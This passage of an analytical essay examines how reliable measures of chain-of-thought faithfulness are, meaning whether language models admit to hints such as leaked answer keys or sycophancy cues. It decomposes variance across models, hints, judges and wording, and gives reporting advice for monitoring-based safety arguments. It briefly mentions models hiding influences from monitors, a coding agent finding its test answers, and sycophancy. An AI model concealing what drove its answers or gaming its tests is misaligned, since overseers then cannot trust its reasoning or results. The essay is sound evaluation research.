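Models A and B both average 60%, but A's rates range from 30% to 90% and B's only from 50% to 70%. Using more hints would make the averages more reliable, but they still wouldn't show this difference.

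### Interaction or noise?

The table cannot show whether Model A is especially open about leaked keys or scored high by chance, because it has only one rate for each combination of model and hint. The leftover variance of 100 could reflect either or both. Larger studies have the same problem. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400 automated essay scores, but with only one score per combination of conditions, it has to treat the most complex interaction as error.

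Repeating the test separates noise from interaction. Suppose an evaluator retests each model with the same hints on new questions, and the rates for the same model and hint have a variance of 60 between repeats. Noise then accounts for 60 of the 100 and interaction for the other 40.

Interaction counts as error only if we want to generalise to other hints. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats questions and prompt wordings as samples from a larger set, since evaluators want to draw conclusions about questions they did not ask. It treats models as fixed, since evaluators usually choose them on purpose. Hints can be treated either way. If a company cares only about the three hints in the table, A's openness about leaked keys is part of what the average should measure. Then only the noise is error, and the three-hint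 average has a reliability of .93 for both ranking and level.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) for the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. A faithfulness rate can be a good measure of how faithful a model's reasoning is on the tested questions but a poor measure of how faithful it is across that wider set.

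### What studies of language models have found

Researchers have recently divided language models' scores in this way, but for accuracy, safety ratings and text annotation, not for transparency.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured noise by running each system 30 times on six tasks, including number puzzles and sonnets. About three quarters of the variation in scores on individual questions came from identifiable sources, mainly the task, the system, the question and their combinations. Whole runs that went unusually well or badly accounted for only about 1%. The remaining quarter came from the same system doing better or worse on the same question from one run to the next.

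Much of this noise cancels out in an average over many questions, but it can still affect comparisons. On one task, the best prompting strategy beat its closest competitor in only 77% of paired runs. The variation also persisted at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model picks its words least randomly. Young used that setting and ran each hinted question once, so his rates probably contain some of this noise.

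Changes in wording can affect a model's score more than chance differences between whole runs. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, extra spaces and other changes that left the meaning of a question intact. For each model, it separated variation between questions from variation between wordings of the same question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in only two. Wording then accounts for two thirds of the variance in its right and wrong answers (.125 of .1875).

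In the real data, wording accounted for up to half of a model's variance, and a single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their figures for wording include some noise and are best read as upper limits.

The largest source of error depends on the test. Messing examined a safety benchmark on which three language models judged 141 replies. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall safety rate, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, about 80% of the uncertainty came from the choice of questions.

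An evaluator can use such figures to decide what to add to a test. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings on the safety benchmark, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating everything eight times would reduce it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

In practice, scores can also be more reliable for ranking items than for stating their level. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven language models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and climate risk. On average, 34% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33% from some models giving higher scores in general, and 32% from interaction and noise. With these shares, an average over the seven models would have a reliability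 of .88 for ranking calls and .79 for stating their level. The seven-model average met the paper's reliability threshold of .80 on 10 of the 13 measures for ranking, but on only five for level.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports the decomposition closest to transparency. It covers six models and four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for instance by dividing a task among several copies of it. A single safety score had an estimated reliability of .25 (95% confidence interval 0 to .88), so it could be nearly useless or quite good. Gringras concludes that a single score should not decide whether a model is deployed.

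In one very large interaction, a scaffold that divided up the questions made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8 points on the same questions. The scaffold also removed the answer options from the instructions given to most copies of the model, so the change in format may explain more of the effect than the division of labour does.

### A rough estimate for faithfulness

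There seems to be no published generalizability study of faithfulness, but Young's rates for 12 models and five hints are enough for a rough estimate. The steps used for the invented table attribute about 9% of the total variance to models (48), 50% to hints (262) and 41% to interaction and noise combined (218). The models' share is half the 18% found earlier because this method removes the interaction and noise mixed into the models' averages.

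| Hints in the average | Ranking | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .18 | .09 |
| 5 | .52 | .33 |
| 20 | .81 | .67 |
| 40 | .90 | .80 |

The .52 is a little higher than the .45 calculated earlier from correlations, which ignore how widely the rates for each hint are spread. The difference is unimportant because, with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for the .52 runs from about 0 to .84.

These figures imply that two models' five-hint averages must differ by about 18 points before we can be confident that the same model would lead on other hints. Seed-1.6-Flash trails most of the other models by at least that much, but GPT-OSS-120B (65.1%) and Qwen3.5-27B (69.5%) are only 4.4 points apart.

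A score for openness about leaked answers might be worth publishing even if a score for faithfulness in general is not. The three hints that present the answer as coming from an official key had an average pairwise correlation of .65, so an average over them has a reliability of about .85 for ranking models on hints of that kind. Without Seed-1.6-Flash, the reliability is about .76.

The published outputs include the verdicts of all three of Young's judges on each influenced case, so they would allow a better estimate. Different questions with the same hint could serve as repeats, which would separate most of the noise from the interaction, and the analysis could include the judge as another source of variance. But Young wrote only one version of each hint, so separating the effect of a hint's type from the effect of its wording would require new data with several wordings of each type.

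### Choosing a summary to fit its use

An average is suitable for comparing models over a defined set of situations if everyone uses the same set and weights. It is most informative when one model is better throughout. In Young's data, this is true of only 12 of the 66 pairs of models. In the other 54, each model has a higher rate than the other on at least one hint.

Someone choosing a model for a particular job needs its profile, meaning the rate at which it acknowledges influences in each situation. Suppose that in a tutoring service with long conversations, 80% of the influences on answers come from the model's own earlier answers and 10% from each of the other two hints in the invented table. Model A would then acknowledge 39% of influences and Model B 53%. If 80% came from leaked keys instead, as might happen with a coding agent that finds the answers to its tests, A would acknowledge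 81% and B 67%. Although the two models have the same average, B would be more transparent in the tutoring service and A would be more transparent as the coding agent.

Similarly, in Young's data, Nemotron-Nano-9B and Step-3.5-Flash both average 61.0% with equal weights, but Nemotron's rates range from 54% to 75% and Step's from 14% to 97%. Step would be a good choice if the main concern were stolen answer keys, but a very poor one if the concern were the model sticking to its earlier answers.

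For a safety argument, the lowest rate matters most, because a monitor has to work in whatever situation arises, including one an attacker chooses. By this measure, B is better than A and Nemotron is far better than Step.

The lowest measured rate is also partly due to chance. If a model's true rate were 60% on each of five hints, with 50 influenced cases per hint, the lowest of its five measured rates would average about 52%. An evaluator should therefore retest the worst situation on new cases. A safety argument also needs reason to think that untested situations are no worse than the tested ones.

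### The case for a single score

A single score is easy to use. Young's 12 models have 60 rates under one judge and 180 under three, and few people choosing a model will study them all. Averaging also reduces noise, as Epstein argued.

Averaging over several judges and prompts can also make results harder to manipulate. Messing considers a developer who submits 27 versions of a model to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that compares chatbots' replies, and publishes only the best result. With a single AI judge and prompt, the developer could expect to gain 56 rating points from noise alone. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the gain to 32 points.

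Single scores are also useful for tracking progress, although they can hide a decline. From DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the equal-weight average rose by 8 points and the rate rose on all five hints, so the average is a fair summary. From QwQ-32B to Qwen3.5-27B, the average rose by almost 16 points, which looks more impressive on its own, but the rate on sycophancy hints fell.

Averaging cannot remove errors that all the judges share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and combining their ratings made them a less accurate measure of how much pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, so changing the model or prompt would have left most of the error.

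The most serious limitation is that researchers chose the hints by hand, but the formulas for new hints assume that the tested ones are a random sample from a wider set. Nobody knows how often real users quote a professor or expose an answer key, so an average over these hints does not estimate how often a model acknowledges influences in ordinary use.

Testing more questions with the same hints would not solve this, and could give false confidence. In Messing's simulations of chatbot comparisons with one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% confidence interval performed reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the correct value only 78% of the time. The extra data had narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and prompt, just as extra questions would narrow it around the result for the hints tested.

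It would be better to sample situations from actual use. Karvonen and colleagues' system, which searches mostly real user prompts for causes of odd behaviour, is one example of how this might work. Until someone samples this way to measure faithfulness, equal weights are a convention, and a developer with good information about its own users should replace them.

### What a report should state

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. For faithfulness, Young recommends describing the judge in full, applying at least two judges to the same cases, and giving the resulting range instead of one figure. This need not be expensive, since having Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 cases cost $48.99. A report that lets readers choose the summary they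 need would state:

- the model version, system prompt and settings, and whether the judge read the raw reasoning or a summary
- the exact wording of each hint and how the researchers chose the hints
- for each hint, how often it changed the answer, the number of influenced cases and the faithfulness rate
- how any average weights the hints
- the judge's full instructions, and the rates under at least one other judge
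- how much the rates changed when the researchers repeated the test or reworded the hints
- whether the score is meant to support a ranking, a level or a guaranteed minimum, and in which situations
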